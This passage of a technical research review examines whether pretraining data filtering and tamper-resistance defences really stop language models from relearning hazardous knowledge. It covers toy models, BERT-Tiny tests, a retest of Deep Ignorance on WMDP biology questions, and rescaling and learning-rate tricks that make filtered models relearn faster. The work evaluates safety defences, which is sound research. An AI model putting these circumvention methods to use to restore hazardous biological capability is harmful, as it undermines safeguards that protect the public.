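A guarantee could still be useful if every model whose output contains no information about the correct answer were slow to retrain. The researchers rule this out with a model whose input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and whose correct answer is $Y=X$. The model outputs $aX$, with $a=0$ at release, so its output is always zero and contains no information about $Y$. Fine-tuning minimises $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a=0$ is $-1$, so a single step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero.

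Filtering can produce the same model. If training on the remaining data changes only other weights, $a$ stays at zero and the weights are independent of the harmful dataset. Both measures of information are then zero, yet recovery takes one update.

The example is deliberately easy because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to learn to pass it on. It disproves a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that real models without information usually recover quickly. A model with zero information may also never recover. If the output is $abX$ and the weights $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

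A model can also keep all the information about a harmful example while the harmful behaviour fades. The researchers consider a model with one weight that trains on a single harmful example among many safe ones. Each later safe update shrinks the weight but keeps its sign, which reveals the harmful label. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 training updates, the weight ends at a size of 0.1 if the harmful example comes last and about 0.0006 if it comes first. The information about the label is the same in both cases, and fine-tuning at the same step size takes 7 or 8 updates to reach a loss of 0.1, so the order changes the recovery time only slightly.

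Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the effect of feature scale using a frozen Pythia-160M model with an added layer for classifying news. They initialized the layer so that its output was constant and shrank the fixed features it received. The information remained zero, but the median recovery time rose from 1 update to 306, and to more than 500 with even smaller features. A higher learning rate cancels this effect exactly, so an attacker can easily overcome it.

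In another test, they trained the small language model BERT-Tiny to lose the distinction between two classes of news. The model relearned it in 280 updates, while a rescaled copy with the same outputs and internal representations took 25. A version of BERT-Tiny that had never trained on this news dataset took about 75 to learn it. The comparison between the model and its rescaled copy used only one random seed. Both learned fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

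### The retest of Deep Ignorance

Filtering pretraining data has reportedly made models much more resistant to retraining than most defences added after pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

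They reported that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences they compared could withstand. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering. One of the post-training defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikitext quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt.

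The comparison of filtered and unfiltered models described earlier comes from a retest by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, who used the most strongly filtered model. They fine-tuned both models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, held back another 100, and repeated the attack on copies with rescaled queries and keys. One rescaling made the filtered model learn faster, and another made the unfiltered model learn more slowly.

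| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions (%) | Final accuracy, held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

On the training questions, rescaling closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. Slowing the unfiltered model reversed it, even though that model had trained on the hazardous documents. A developer could therefore get similar results on this test without filtering.

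The researchers describe the original tamper resistance as "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but elsewhere they restrict their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion, because they used three random seeds, one learning rate and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and stopped after 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study.

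The attacks also differed, in that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific documents, whereas the retest used the exam questions themselves. A model can learn test-taking tricks from such questions without learning much biology. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark. The filtered model with its original weights scored about the same on the held-out questions. Because of this shortcut, O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on questions that are harder to guess, and on a version that scores each answer separately.

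The retest also did not include an unfiltered model sped up by rescaling, although an attacker would use the fastest available version of each model. If rescaling helps the unfiltered model too, the advantage of filtering could return. Even when only the filtered model was sped up, it remained six points behind the unfiltered one on held-out questions, though this difference is uncertain because there were only 100 questions.

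Rosati, Zeng and colleagues had already found that the filtered model's resistance depends on the attacker's settings. At one learning rate, its accuracy was still below 48% after 510 updates, but at three times that rate it passed 60% after about 126, without any rescaling.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the retest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again find that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning after pretraining. They also combined filtering with gradient ascent on medical text during pretraining. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to reach an unfiltered model's loss. This test is closer to the original attack because it measures learning from documents. One would have to compare the fastest rescaled version of each model to find out whether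 the difference is a real barrier.

### Rankings that change with the coordinates

A ranking of parameters by meta-gradient holds only for the parameterisation, optimiser and optimiser settings used to compute it. The exact one-step values in the two-parameter model show how easily the order changes.

| Starting weights $(a,\,b)$ | Attacker's step size | Meta-gradient on $a$ | Meta-gradient on $b$ |
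|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0.1)$ | 0.1 | −0.101 | −0.020 |
| $(0,\,3)$ | 0.1 | −0.033 | −0.060 |
| $(0,\,2)$ | 0.1 | −0.732 | −0.240 |
| $(0,\,2)$ | 0.2 | −0.096 | −0.160 |

The models at $(0,\,0.1)$ and $(0,\,3)$ are rescaled versions of each other, but they differ in whether $a$ or $b$ has the larger meta-gradient. At $(0,\,2)$, doubling the attacker's step size switches which meta-gradient is larger without any change to the model.

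The same problem affects defences that protect the weights with the largest gradients. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) points out that this criterion generally selects different directions after a change of coordinates. In its experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept more of its safety training during fine-tuning on school mathematics when the protected components came from a reparameterised space than when they were whole neurons or principal output directions in the original space. The methods also differed in how finely they selected components, so the coordinates may not explain the whole difference.

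A developer could look for a more stable ranking by repeating the calculation with several rescaled copies of the model and several optimisers, and keeping only the layers that rank highly each time. The developer could also simulate the attack with natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much the model's outputs change. With small enough steps, it follows the same path in any coordinates. But attackers usually use Adam, so this ranking might not predict how fast a real attack would work.

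For a defence, the more direct remedy is to include attacks on rescaled copies of the model in the simulation. TAR varied the data and learning rate in its simulated attacks but always started from the weights without rescaling them, so its outer loop did not penalise resistance that rescaling could remove.
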